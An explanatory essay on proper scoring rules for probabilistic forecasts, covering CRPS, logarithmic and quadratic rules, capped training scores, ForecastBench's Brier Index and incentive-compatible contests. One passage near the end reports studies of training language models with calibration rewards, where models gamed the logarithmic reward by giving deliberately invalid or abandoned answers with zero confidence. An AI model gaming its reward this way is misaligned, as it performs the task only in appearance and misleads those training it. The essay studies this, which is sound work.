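The second term penalizes probability far from the truth. Alone, it would reward a forecaster for claiming certainty about her median, so the first term gives credit for spread to remove that incentive. For a forecast that spreads its probability evenly over 1800 to 1900, the first term is 16.7. If the bridge opened in 1850, the average distance from the truth is 25 years and the score is −8.3. If it opened in 1900, the average distance is 50 years and the score is −33.3. Someone who only says "1850" loses one point for each year of error, so the CRPS can compare single-number forecasts with distributions.

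The formula also works for ensemble weather forecasts, which have no density. Waghmare and Ziegel describe the CRPS as the most popular score for numerical forecasts in meteorology.

This is how the three main rules fare on the four conditions:

| Condition | Interval score | Logarithmic score of a density | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proper | yes | yes | yes |
| Strictly proper | for the two quantiles only | for distributions with a density | for distributions with a finite mean |
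| Smooth | continuous, with limited slope and kinks | no limit on slope as the density nears zero | continuous, with limited slope |
| Prediction-monotonic | rises as either end moves towards the truth | rises with the density at the truth | rises as probability moves towards the truth from either side |

For the CRPS, limited slope means that moving each part of the forecast's probability by at most a distance d changes the score by at most 2d.

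Gneiting and Raftery compared several rules on 16,015 forecasts of air pressure in the Pacific Northwest. Each forecast was a bell curve centred on the average of five model runs. The runs agreed with each other too closely, and the typical error was 1.55 times their typical spread. The question was how much to widen the curves. These are the multiples of the runs' spread that gave the best average scores:

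| Rule | Best multiple of the spread |
|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 2.41 |
| Quadratic, for densities | 2.18 |
| Spherical, for densities | 1.84 |
| CRPS | 1.62 |
| Height of the density | 0.05 |
| Probability within 1 millibar of the truth | 0.02 |

The last two rules are improper, and following them would have made overconfident forecasts far worse. Wider curves scored better under all four proper rules, but the best width differed between rules.

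### Credit for being close

Suppose the bridge opened in 1850. One forecaster spread her probability evenly over 1851 to 1861, and another over 1951 to 1961. Under the logarithmic score, both get minus infinity because both gave the true date a density of zero. Under the CRPS, the first gets −4.3 and the second −104.3.

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) gives credit for probability placed near the true value, even if the forecaster gave the true value itself no chance. This property is called sensitivity to distance. The logarithmic score lacks it because it is local, meaning that it depends only on the forecast density at the outcome. It is essentially the only smooth, proper local rule.

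The looser kind of locality, in which neighbouring outcomes also count, has a counterpart for densities. *Local proper scoring rules of order two* (2011) considers rules whose score may also depend on the density's slope and curvature at the outcome. The best known, the Hyvärinen score, doesn't change if we multiply the whole density by a constant, so it too helps when the probabilities are hard to calculate. But these rules don't reward probability placed close to the outcome either, and they need a density that is positive everywhere. If a forecast consists of two separate humps, the Hyvärinen score is the same whether the forecaster splits her probability 90–10 or 10–90 between them.

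### The dispute over locality

Du (2020), in *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, argues that sensitivity to distance can produce perverse results. For any given forecast, the CRPS is highest when the outcome falls at the forecast's median, however little probability the forecaster put there. Du's example uses two forecasts with two humps each. We can turn it into a storm approaching a harbour:

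- Ann says the storm will pass 75–125 km north of the harbour or 75–125 km south of it, with a 50% chance of each.
- Ben says it will pass within 25 km of the harbour or 175–225 km north of it, with a 50% chance of each.

The storm hits the harbour. Ann gave this no chance, but her CRPS of −45.8 is better than Ben's −52.1. Her logarithmic score is minus infinity, and Ben's is −4.6.

Du calls a scoring rule "implausible" if a forecast can score worse than another no matter how many times more density it gives the outcome. The CRPS and the quadratic and spherical scores for densities are all implausible in this sense. Under the logarithmic score, a forecast that gives the outcome twice the density of another always scores one bit better.

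Defenders of the CRPS can answer that Ann was closer. Half of Ben's probability was about 200 km from where the storm went, while all of Ann's was within 125 km. Gneiting and Raftery consider credit for closeness especially desirable when forecasts have several humps, the same case Du uses against it. Waghmare and Ziegel add that the logarithmic score can penalize a forecast heavily for a low density at the outcome, however close the forecast was overall.

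Which forecast was better depends on what its users needed to know. The CRPS adds up a forecast's scores on one-sided questions, such as "Will the storm pass no more than 150 km north of the harbour?" Ann was certain that it would and Ben gave it 50%, so her forecast was more useful to someone who lives 150 km up the coast. But it was disastrous for the harbourmaster, who needed to know whether the storm would pass within 25 km on either side, which no one-sided question captures.

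The dispute concerns flawed forecasts. If Ben's probabilities were correct, he would beat Ann on average under both rules. But real forecasts are always somewhat wrong, and strictly proper rules can then rank them differently even with unlimited data. Du illustrates this with outcomes that follow a bell curve, which one forecaster makes too wide and another too narrow. These are the expected scores when the true standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is 1:

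| Reported standard deviation | Logarithmic | Quadratic | Spherical | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | −1.42 | 0.282 | 0.531 | −0.564 |
| 2 | −1.74 | 0.216 | 0.475 | −0.656 |
| ½ | −2.23 | 0.149 | 0.475 | −0.610 |

The logarithmic and quadratic scores rank the wide forecast higher, the CRPS ranks the narrow one higher, and the spherical score ranks them equally. However, the CRPS doesn't always favour narrow forecasts. Machete shows that it gives two forecasts the same expected score when their errors in density are equal and opposite.

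Du also objects that the CRPS can rank forecasts differently when we change the scale. Suppose one forecaster says 3 mm of rain will fall, another says 18 mm, and 10 mm falls. Their errors are 7 mm and 8 mm, so the first has the better CRPS. If we measure rainfall by its logarithm, the errors are 1.20 and 0.59, so the second does. Differences in the logarithmic score of a density are the same on either scale. The objection to the CRPS has little force for a user who cares about millimetres, because the error in millimetres is the one that matters to them.

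Du recommends always including the logarithmic score in an evaluation. This seems sensible when forecasts have densities, because the score identifies forecasts like Ann's that rule out what happens. Whether forecasts should also get credit for putting probability near the outcome remains an open question.

### Averaging over easy and hard quantities

The CRPS has the same unit as the quantity being forecast. Changing from knots to km/h multiplies everyone's score by the same number, so it can't change a ranking. But if an evaluator averages scores over many quantities, the most uncertain ones may dominate the average.

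*Local scale invariance and robustness of proper scoring rules* (Bolin and Wallin, 2019) considers two quantities with standard deviations of 0.1 and 1. If a forecaster reports twice the correct standard deviation for each, she expects to lose 0.009 points on the first and 0.092 on the second under the CRPS. Under the logarithmic score, she expects to lose 0.32 on each. If the evaluator averages the CRPS over both quantities, a forecaster who does well on the second can therefore win despite doing much worse on the first. In a network of weather stations, remote stations would count the most, because their readings are the hardest to predict from neighbouring stations.

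Bolin and Wallin propose a scaled version,

SCRPS = −(average of |X−x|)/(average of |X−X′|) − ½ ln(average of |X−X′|),

which is still proper and doesn't need a density. Doubling the standard deviation then costs 0.14 points for either quantity. They add that equal treatment isn't always desirable. If the forecasts are of disease cases by county, it gives a person in a small county more weight than a person in a large one.

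Scaling doesn't protect the average score from outliers. King (2023), in *Choosing the right forecast*, explains that Bolin and Wallin modified the scaled score to limit the effect of outliers, but the modified version no longer treats all scales alike. They conjecture that no proper rule can both limit that effect and treat all scales alike.

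## Choosing between rules that meet the conditions

The choice between proper rules matters because real forecasters make mistakes, and the rules penalize those mistakes differently. Machete quotes Savage's remark that any criteria for choosing "must arise out of departures of actual subjects from the ideal".

### The rules side by side

In this table, "smooth" means only that the score never jumps. Apart from the two columns on monotonicity, the entries are for yes/no questions.

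| Rule | Proper | Strictly proper | Smooth | Monotonic, yes/no questions | Monotonic in the outcome's probability, three or more outcomes | Bounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | no | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Zero-one | yes | no | no | with ties | no | yes |
| Threshold | yes | no | no | with ties | yes/no questions only | yes |
| BitBets | yes | no | no | with ties | yes/no questions only | with a limit on bets |
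| Quadratic | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Spherical | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Logarithmic | yes | yes | yes, but with unlimited slope | yes | yes | no |
| Penalised Brier | depends on ties | depends on ties | no | yes | no | yes |
| Greenberg's capped rule | yes | from 1% to 99% | yes, with kinks | from 1% to 99% | no | yes |

"With ties" means that a better forecast never scores lower but often scores the same.

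Threshold rules and BitBets apply only to yes/no questions. A designer could ask a separate threshold question about each of several outcomes and add up the points, but the total wouldn't be monotonic in the probability given to the outcome that happens. Suppose the outcomes are A, B and C, every cutoff is 50%, each forecast on the correct side of its cutoff earns half a point, and A happens. Forecasts of 40% for A, 30% for B and 30% for C earn one point in total, because those for B and C are correctly below 50%. Forecasts of 45%, 55% and 0% earn only half a point, although they give A a higher probability.

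BitBets is bounded only if the organiser limits the number of bets.

The penalised Brier rule deducts points from the quadratic score when the forecast's top choice is wrong. Ahmadian showed that the rule is improper if every outcome tied for top choice counts as right. Its score also jumps wherever the top choice changes.

### No rule meets every condition

With three or more outcomes, no rule is strictly proper, continuous, bounded and monotonic in the outcome's probability. Only the logarithmic rule meets all of these conditions except boundedness, since its losses have no limit.

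A designer has to give up at least one requirement. The linear rule is not proper, but it meets all the other requirements. Under the quadratic and spherical rules, a forecast can give the actual outcome a higher probability and still score worse. The logarithmic rule has unbounded losses.

Requiring only propriety instead of strict propriety hardly helps. Even if we also allow ties, the score must still be a multiple of the logarithm plus a constant for each outcome. Losses are bounded only if the multiplier is zero, and then the forecast doesn't affect the score.

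A better solution is to restrict the forecasts. If a forecaster has to give every outcome a probability of at least 1%, she can't score below ln 0.01, or −4.61. The logarithmic rule meets all four requirements among the forecasts she is allowed to make. However, someone who thinks an outcome has a 0.1% chance can't report that probability.

### What unlimited loss means

Here is what happens to very confident forecasts under the logarithmic and quadratic rules:

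| Forecast | Logarithmic, if right | Logarithmic, if wrong | Quadratic, if right | Quadratic, if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | −0.1054 | −2.30 | 0.9900 | 0.1900 |
| 99% | −0.0101 | −4.61 | 0.9999 | 0.0199 |
| 99.99% | −0.0001 | −9.21 | 1.0000 | 0.0002 |
| 100% | 0 | −∞ | 1 | 0 |

Under the logarithmic rule, a forecaster who says 99.99% instead of 99% gains about 0.01 points each time she is right and loses an extra 4.61 if she is wrong. She needs to be right about 463 times to make up for being wrong once. Under the quadratic rule, she loses only an extra 0.02 if she is wrong.

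Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives a similar warning about moving from 99% to 99.9%. The site rescales the logarithmic score so that a forecast of 50% earns zero and a perfect forecast would earn 100. It accepts only forecasts between 0.1% and 99.9% on yes/no questions, so the best possible score is 99.9 and the worst is −897. As of November 2023, the median score on these questions was 17 and the average was 13, which is consistent with a few very large losses pulling the average down.

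One defence of these losses comes from gambling. Merkle and Steyvers note in *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule* that the logarithmic score describes a bettor who values money by its logarithm. Suppose she has $10,000 and splits it all between bets on "yes" and "no" in proportion to her probabilities, and either bet pays double if it wins. If she believes "yes" has a 99% chance, she puts $100 on "no" and has $200 left if "no" is right. If she believes 99.99%, she puts $1 on "no" and has $2 left. If "yes" is right, the extra confidence earns her only $198 more.

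Another defence of the logarithmic rule is that errors near 0 or 1 can be serious even when the probabilities look close. Suppose a component fails 1% of the time and an engineer says it is 99.99% reliable, understating the risk a hundredfold. Under the quadratic rule, her average loss from this mistake is about the same as if she had given a fair coin a 51% chance of landing heads, while under the logarithmic rule it is about the same as if she had said 63%. A client who has to decide how many spare parts to carry, or whether to fly, has good reason to want the heavier penalty.

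The case against it is strongest when the forecasters are beginners. As with intervals, one very bad guess can ruin a learner's total. Greenberg speculates that after a few such losses people become too afraid to give high probabilities. He also doubts that learners can practice much at these extremes, because they would need an unrealistic number of questions to become calibrated about events that happen one time in a thousand.

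### A score for people in training

Greenberg's app gives its users points immediately after most answers. He wanted them to see at a glance whether they had done well, and drew up a list of traits that a score should have besides propriety:

- Higher scores mean better forecasts, and the score is prediction-monotonic.
- The points a user can gain or lose on one question have fixed limits.
- A right answer never loses points, and a wrong one never gains them.
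- Total uncertainty earns zero.
- The score is continuous.

He bases the list on his experience testing the app with users, but gives no figures for how much each trait helps them learn. Some of his reasons are practical. With an upper limit on scores, users can't do better by putting all their effort into one enormous win. If reporting total uncertainty earns zero, users can do that to skip a question.

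The usual rules fail some of the conditions on this list. Greenberg's version of the quadratic rule gives positive points to anyone who put more than about 29% on the right answer, so a user who gives each of two answers 50% gets half a point without favoring either. The logarithmic rule never gives a positive score, even for a right answer.

Greenberg's solution works for any proper rule. The user chooses an answer and states her confidence in it. The app subtracts the score she would have got by stating the probability of guessing correctly, which is 50% for a true/false question and 25% with four options. It then multiplies the result so that the best allowed forecast earns 10 points. As with any baseline, the subtraction doesn't affect her best report.

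He applied this to the logarithmic rule, with a maximum confidence of 99%. If g is the guessing probability and r is her confidence, her score is

- 10 ln(r/g)/ln(0.99/g) if she is right
- 10 ln[(1−r)/(1−g)]/ln(0.99/g) if she is wrong.

The same method also works with the quadratic rule, which doesn't need a cap. These are the points for a true/false question:

| Confidence | Capped logarithmic, right | Capped logarithmic, wrong | Shifted quadratic, right | Shifted quadratic, wrong |
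|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 2.7 | −3.3 | 3.6 | −4.4 |
| 70% | 4.9 | −7.5 | 6.4 | −9.6 |
| 80% | 6.9 | −13.4 | 8.4 | −15.6 |
| 90% | 8.6 | −23.6 | 9.6 | −22.4 |
| 99% | 10.0 | −57.3 | 10.0 | −29.2 |

The shifted quadratic rule has every trait on Greenberg's list and is strictly proper all the way to 100%. Greenberg chose the logarithmic rule for other reasons, one being that the total doesn't depend on how one groups independent questions. For an app whose users are mostly learning to tell 60% from 80%, the quadratic rule seems at least as good, and its worst loss is about half as large.

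In *BitBets*, Huggard suspects that Greenberg's rule is better for teaching calibration at low confidence and BitBets at high confidence. The weights on cutoffs support this. Under the logarithmic rule, the weight at 99% is about 24 times the weight at 60%. Under the continuous version of BitBets, the ratio is about 970.

### Where the cap matters

Greenberg proves that his rule is proper as long as the forecaster never wants to report a probability outside the allowed range. A probability of 99.9% is outside that range. If the app counts it as 99%, a user who is 99.9% sure expects 9.93 points, compared with 10.03 if the rule had no cap. No other report would give her a higher expected score, but every report of 99% or more would give her the same one. The rule is therefore still proper for her but no longer strictly proper, and the app can't distinguish her from someone who is 99% sure.

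The cap has to apply to the report rather than to the penalty. Suppose the app accepted reports up to 100% and gave the full logarithmic score for right answers, but deducted at most 57.3 points for wrong ones. A user who is 99% sure would then expect 9.33 points for an honest report and 9.47 for claiming certainty. Even a user who is 98% sure would gain by exaggerating, because the penalty stops growing before the reward does.

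Questions with three or more outcomes need more care. Suppose a designer uses the logarithmic rule and counts any probability below 1% as 1%. A forecaster believes that three outcomes have probabilities of 60%, 39.2% and 0.8%. She can report 0% for the last outcome without any extra penalty and divide the spare 0.8% between the other two. This raises her expected score by about 0.008 points, so the rule isn't proper. The designer can avoid the problem by rejecting forecasts that give any outcome less than 1%.

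Greenberg avoids it by scoring only the user's confidence in her chosen answer. But his list requires every right answer to score above every wrong one. As we saw with penalised scores, this rules out monotonicity in the outcome's probability. If A is right, a user who gives A, B and C 34%, 33% and 33% earns 0.2 points, while one who gives them 49%, 51% and 0% loses 2.8.

### How rankings change with the rule

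Several early studies found that the popular rules rank forecasters in much the same way. Merkle and Steyvers tested this on a website where members of the public forecast world events. They found ten people who had all answered the same 21 yes/no questions, and scored them under the quadratic rule, the logarithmic rule and a rule that emphasises high probabilities. These are the ranks of five of them:

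| Forecaster | Quadratic | Logarithmic | Emphasis on high probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1st | 3rd | 2nd |
| 1 | 3rd | 10th | 3rd |
| 5 | 4th | 1st | 5th |
| 7 | 6th | 2nd | 1st |
| 10 | 10th | 6th | 10th |

Forecaster 1 often gave extreme probabilities and was sometimes wrong, which put her near the top under the quadratic rule and last under the logarithmic rule. Across all ten forecasters, the rank correlation between these two rules was only 0.15, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. The rule that emphasises high probabilities had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the quadratic rule and 0.31 with the logarithmic rule.

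With only ten people and 21 questions, luck alone can reorder forecasters of similar skill. But the forecasts and outcomes were the same under all three rules, so the differences between the rankings come entirely from the rules.

The rule that emphasises high probabilities belongs to the beta family, in which the weight on cutoff c is

w(c) = c^(α−1)(1−c)^(β−1).

Setting both α and β to 1 gives the quadratic rule, and setting both to 0 gives the logarithmic rule. The table uses an α of 9 and a β of 3, which puts 4,096 times as much weight on a cutoff of 80% as on one of 20%.

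Merkle and Steyvers also compared 624 people with the average forecast of the crowd. Under the quadratic rule, the average beat 519 of them, or 83%. Under a beta rule with α = 0.4 and β = 3.45, it beat only 333, or 53%. That beta rule heavily penalizes low probabilities for events that happen. On this website, "yes" usually meant a change, such as a new war or the fall of a leader. The average forecast did well when things stayed the same but incurred large penalties when they changed. Individuals predicted change more often and so avoided some of the largest penalties.

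Under the same rule, all forecasts from about 70% to 100% get nearly the same score. The rule is strictly proper, but Merkle and Steyvers call such rules "practically non-strict". A misreport near 80% worsens the expected score by only about 1/240 as much as one of the same size near 5%, so a forecaster who believes the probability is 80% has almost no reason to report it precisely.

They suggest first asking how the client weighs the two kinds of mistake. If a missed coup is three times as bad as a false alarm, the cutoff is 25%, so the designer should choose α and β to make α/(α+β) equal 0.25. With that ratio fixed, larger values of α and β concentrate the weight around the cutoff, which suits a client who is sure how the two mistakes compare, while smaller values spread it out. In their data, the sizes of α and β made little difference to the rankings when the ratio was fixed between 0.2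 and 0.8, but still mattered at more extreme ratios.

Strict propriety stops forecasters from gaining by misreporting, but it leaves the evaluator many rules to choose from. An evaluator who chooses after seeing the forecasts and outcomes can often find a strictly proper rule that favours a preferred forecaster. An evaluator who wants people to trust a ranking should therefore announce the rule before the questions resolve.

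### Scoring an answer and its confidence together

A strictly proper rule can reward a quiz player for answering badly when she chooses her own answer and then states her confidence in it. Suppose the score is minus the squared error of her confidence. If she gives her best answer and is 70% sure of it, she expects −0.21. If she gives an answer she knows is wrong and states 0% confidence, she gets a perfect score of zero.

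An obvious remedy is to add a point for a right answer. If her answer has a probability p of being right and she reports p honestly, she then expects p − p(1−p) = p² points, so she does best to choose the answer most likely to be right. The same remedy fails for the logarithmic rule, and for the squared error if we double it:

| Chance that the answer is right | Point plus quadratic | Point plus doubled quadratic | Point plus logarithmic |
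|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | 0.06 | −0.13 | −0.31 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 |
| 75% | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With the logarithmic rule, a surely wrong answer has a higher expected total than any answer with less than about a 65% chance of being right. If p is the chance of being right and G is the honest-score function, the player's expected total is p + G(p), which rises with p everywhere only if G never falls more steeply than one point per unit of probability. For the quadratic rule, the steepest fall is exactly 1. For the logarithmic rule, G becomes infinitely steep near 0%, so no fixed bonus is large enough to offset the fall. Greenberg's rule avoids the problem by not allowing confidences below the guessing probability. A surely wrong answer then earns at most zero, and any answer better than a guess has a positive expected score.

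People who train language models face the same choice, because rewarding only right answers does not encourage a model to express doubt. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a model with a point for each right answer plus the quadratic score. On questions that require combining facts from several texts, the average gap between its stated confidence and its actual success rate was 0.03, compared with 0.37 for a model rewarded only for right answers. Its accuracy was 62.1%, compared with 63.0%. In mathematics, the gap fell from 0.26 to 0.10 with almost no loss of accuracy. On six unfamiliar sets of questions, the gap was still 0.21. They also tried the logarithmic score on a game of predicting the next draw from five options. That model learned to give an invalid answer with 0% confidence every time, while the model trained with the quadratic score was right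 34.4% of the time. On the text questions, however, the logarithmic score lowered accuracy only to 59.5%.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, found that a smaller model did give up on real questions, especially hard ones. These are its accuracies on a similar set of text questions:

| Reward | Easy questions | Hard questions |
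|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 63% | 21% |
| Point plus quadratic | 63% | 20% |
| Point plus doubled quadratic | 53% | 10% |
| Point plus logarithmic | 20% | 2% |
| Point plus logarithmic, divided by 5.3 | 63% | 21% |

Dividing the logarithmic score by ln 202 (about 5.3) removes the incentive to give up as long as confidence stays above about 0.5%. The doubled quadratic score caused harm even though it is bounded, so limiting losses is enough only if the point for a right answer is large enough to match them.

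A limit on losses is not necessary either. Tan and colleagues also tested a reward of r for a right answer and r + ln(1−r) for a wrong one, the rule that Pruss's formula produces from the linear score. Its penalty for confident mistakes has no limit, but an honest model's expected reward is always higher for an answer that is more likely to be right. The model kept most of its accuracy on the text questions, with 61% on easy ones and 19% on hard ones. It did worse on a set of difficult mathematics problems, getting 33% of the easier ones right, compared with 53% for a model rewarded only for right answers.

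## Rankings, prizes and rescaled scores

A proper rule rewards honesty when forecasters want the most points on average. But organisers often convert the points into something else, such as an index, a leaderboard rank or a share of a prize. A forecaster who cares about that result may do better by misreporting, even if the original rule is strictly proper.

### The Brier Index

ForecastBench compares the forecasts of AI systems with those of superforecasters, people who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting tournaments. In March 2026 it adopted a new headline score:

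Brier Index = (1 − √(average squared error)) × 100%.

*Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, by Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, argues that squared errors mean little to most readers. At the time, superforecasters had an average squared error of 0.086 and the best AI systems had 0.103. These became 70.6% and 67.9% on the new index, which gives 100% to perfect forecasts and 50% to a constant forecast of 50%.

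They first called the index strictly proper because it always rises when the squared error falls, but they withdrew the claim in a correction dated 5 March 2026, after readers objected. With a single question, the square root of the squared error is the absolute error, |r−o|, so the index is the linear rule expressed as a percentage. A forecaster who believes the probability is 70% therefore gets the best expected score by reporting 100%.

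The distortion shrinks as the number of questions grows. Suppose a forecaster gives each of several independent events a 70% chance. These are the reports that maximise her expected index:

| Number of questions | Best report on each |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 100% |
| 3 | 87% |
| 5 | 76% |
| 10 | 72% |

The distortion comes from the curve of the square root. Cutting the average squared error from 0.04 to 0.01 adds 10 points to the index, while cutting it from 0.36 to 0.33 adds fewer than 3. She can therefore raise her expected index with forecasts that do even better when most of the events happen and worse when they don't. With hundreds of independent questions, luck hardly affects her average squared error. The error stays within a narrow range where the curve is almost straight, so the index behaves like an affine transformation. If the questions all depend on the same election, however,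 the distortion can be as bad with a hundred questions as with one.

The switch didn't change the rankings on ForecastBench, because the benchmark averages the squared errors before taking the square root, so a lower average always gives a higher index. Taking the square root for each question before averaging could have changed the order. Suppose one forecaster is off by 0.3 on both of two questions, while another is exactly right on the first and off by 0.5 on the second. The first forecaster has the lower average squared error (0.09 against 0.125), but the second has the lower average absolute error (0.25 against 0.30).

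Rescaling changes the gaps between scores, so it also changes any trend line fitted to them. Kučinskas and colleagues extended a straight line through the AI systems' past results and projected that the systems would match superforecasters in March 2027 on squared error and in May 2027 on the index. Progress has been faster than either projection, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

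ForecastBench also corrects for difficulty by subtracting an estimate of each question's difficulty from the squared error (*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, 2026). Like any baseline, this doesn't affect a forecaster's best report under the quadratic rule, but it makes comparisons depend on the estimates. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* notes that the superforecasters answered their questions in mid-2024, while the newer AI systems answered different ones. *The copier line* reports that, although the superforecasters' adjusted score stayed the same, their published index fell by 4.7 points in four months because the value that anchors the rescaling had risen by 37%.

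### Prizes for first place

If only the top scorer wins a prize, a high expected score is useful to a forecaster only as far as it helps her beat the others. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, give an example with one event and two forecasters. The first believes the event has an 80% chance, and the second believes it has a 90% chance. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she reports 95% instead, she wins whenever the event happens, so her chance of winning rises to 80% by her own estimate, even though her expected quadratic score falls from 0.84 to 0.82.

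The winner of a 2017 college basketball prediction contest on the data-science site Kaggle said he did this deliberately. He built one model of the games and another of his competitors' likely submissions, then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five.

Exaggeration can help even a perfect forecaster. In *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, Sempere and Lawsen (2021) simulated a tournament of five numerical questions in which one player knew the true distributions and 30 rivals didn't. Reporting honestly gave this player a 13.5% chance of finishing in the top three. Misreporting the spread on two of the questions raised it to 17.3%. In tournaments with more than about ten questions, distorting the forecast on a single question helped much less.

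### Lotteries that restore honesty

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest can make the honest report a forecaster's only best choice if the forecasts and outcomes fully determine the winner. On a single yes/no question, with the rivals' reports fixed, each report a forecaster could make has one of four results: she wins whatever happens, only if the event happens, only if it doesn't, or never. She can choose among infinitely many reports, so many of them must give the same result.

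Their solution is to draw the winner by lottery. In the Event Lotteries Forecasting Competition, or ELF, a forecaster competing with n−1 others on one event wins with probability

1/n + (1/n) × (her score − the others' average score),

where the scores come from a strictly proper rule that keeps them between 0 and 1. These probabilities are never negative and always add up to 1. Her chance of winning is an affine transformation of her own score, so her best report is her belief. Because she can only win or lose, her attitude to risk doesn't matter either.

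With the two forecasters above, the first one's chances, by her own estimate, are:

| Her report | Ordinary contest | ELF with the quadratic rule |
|---|---|---|
| 80% (honest) | 20% | 50.5% |
| 95% | 80% | 49.4% |

A simpler lottery, in which each forecaster's chance of winning is their score divided by the total of all the scores, doesn't work. The total depends on the outcome, so a point adds more to a forecaster's chance of winning under one outcome than under the other.

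ELF's drawback is that the prize depends heavily on luck. Witkowski and colleagues prove that, under mild technical conditions, no other strictly honest contest picks the more accurate forecaster more often when there are two forecasters and one event. For many independent events, they propose I-ELF, which holds a separate lottery for each event and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. I-ELF almost always picks the best forecaster if there are enough events, but it may need many.

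Suppose every event has a chance of either 80% or 20%, and one forecaster knows which, and her only rival always says 50%. Under the quadratic rule, she wins each lottery with probability 0.545. She has about an 82% chance of winning the prize after 100 events, and about 96% after 400. In an ordinary contest with the same honest reports, she would win more than 99.9% of the time after 100 events.

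*WOMAC* (Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues, 2025) cites a result that ELF needs about n log n events with n forecasters, while an ordinary contest among honest forecasters needs only about log n. In 2021, Frongillo and colleagues proposed a compromise that adds random noise when selecting the winner. It needs only about log n events, but forecasters report something close to their beliefs instead of their exact beliefs. As far as Srinivasan and colleagues know, no serious competition has used either method, partly because organisers don't want chance to decide the winner.

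### Who exaggerates and who hedges

Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2025) show in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* that a large number of questions does not always make forecasters honest in an ordinary contest. Many organisers keep this format and hope that having many questions will be enough.

A forecaster who expects to lose needs an unusually good result to finish in front, so she wants her score to vary more and exaggerates her reports. A forecaster who is far ahead wants the opposite, so she hedges by moving her reports towards her rivals'. Hedging makes an upset less likely but lowers her expected score.

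In their example, each event is the toss of a biased coin. One forecaster knows which side each coin favours and by how much, and the rest know nothing and say 50%. Suppose the favoured side has a 90% chance. If she reports 90% under the quadratic rule, she beats her rivals only when the favoured side comes up more than 70% of the time. If she reports 70%, halfway between her belief and theirs, she wins whenever it comes up more than 60% of the time. Reporting 70% lowers her expected score from 0.91 to 0.87 per event, but with ten events it raises her chance of winning from 96% to 99%.

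Monroe and colleagues prove that the incentive to hedge remains in this example however many events there are. With 32 or more, reporting 70% beats every strategy that stays very close to her beliefs, as long as the others report close to theirs. But the gain soon becomes tiny. With 32 events, hedging reduces her chance of losing from about 1 in 1,200 to about 1 in 180,000. She might not bother to hedge, but she gains nothing from honesty either, so an organiser who wants accurate probabilities has little influence over the best forecaster.

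They also find that two forecasters will be nearly honest if each thinks the contest is fairly even and is unsure enough about the events and the other's reports. A forecaster's chance of winning then rises almost linearly with her score on any one question, so nearly the same report maximises both. More questions reduce the distortion only while the contest stays close, and if one forecaster is slightly better, enough questions will put her far ahead.

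The proof covers only two forecasters. With more, each has to beat the best of the others, which again rewards exaggeration. Monroe and colleagues suggest that organisers reveal less on the leaderboard during a contest, so that fewer people know they are far ahead or far behind. They also conjecture that an ordinary contest with enough events will still pick the best forecaster with high probability, even if many reports are dishonest. If so, dishonest reports may matter less to an organiser who only wants to find talent than to one who wants to use the forecasts.

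### Scoring against the best forecasters

Much of the trouble comes from luck in the outcomes. If an event with a 5% chance happens, a good forecaster who said 6% gets a terrible score, while a reckless one who said 60% does well. In a contest with 1,000 entrants, a reckless forecaster will probably be lucky often enough to win.

WOMAC ("Wisdom of the Most Accurate Crowd") scores each forecaster without a lottery. It measures how far her forecast is from a combined forecast of her most accurate rivals, instead of from the outcome. In the version that Srinivasan and colleagues prefer, the target is a simple average of the forecasts of the top few per cent of rivals, chosen by their squared errors against actual outcomes. If that average is 4% for an unlikely event, a forecaster who said 6% scores well even if the event happens.

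Two theorems motivate the idea. If organisers could score forecasters against the true probabilities, honest reporting would be a best response when the other forecasters are honest, under assumptions such as bell-shaped errors and no prior expectation about the answer. Under similar assumptions, the best forecaster is more likely to win when the target is less noisy. Neither theorem proves that WOMAC itself makes people honest.

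WOMAC can reward a forecaster for hiding what she knows. Suppose she has private evidence that puts an event at 90%, and she expects the average of her best rivals' forecasts to be 60%. Reporting 60% minimizes her expected squared distance from that average, so if she cares about her score on this question, she has a reason to report 60% instead of 90%. Srinivasan and colleagues argue that forecasters needn't worry about guessing each other's guesses, because the outcomes determine whose forecasts count. Using outcomes this way protects the target from weak forecasters, but it can't add information that none of her rivals has.

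The evidence that WOMAC identifies skill is better. Srinivasan and colleagues applied it to a 2023 contest in which 1,683 people answered the same 50 questions, and to 304 active forecasters in a US government programme. They computed scores on some of the questions and checked how well these matched squared errors on others. In both datasets, WOMAC scores predicted later accuracy better than ordinary scores based on the same number of questions did. The participants didn't know about WOMAC, so we can't tell from the data how they would have responded to it.

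### Which questions to answer

Platforms usually let forecasters choose their questions, and a rule that makes honesty best on every question can still discourage people from answering some of them. Under the quadratic rule, an honest forecaster with belief p expects to score 1 − p(1−p). If her average so far is 0.91, she expects a new question to raise it only if she believes the probability is below 10% or above 90%. Sempere and Lawsen point out that this holds even if she knows the exact probability of every event. An honest forecast of 60% is certain to lower her average, because it scores at most 0.84.

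Comparing her with the crowd doesn't remove the problem if the platform averages the differences. When the crowd says 5% and she knows the event won't happen, reporting 0% gains her only 0.0025 on the crowd. Good forecasters tend to average a lead of 0.05 or more, so this correct answer would lower her average.

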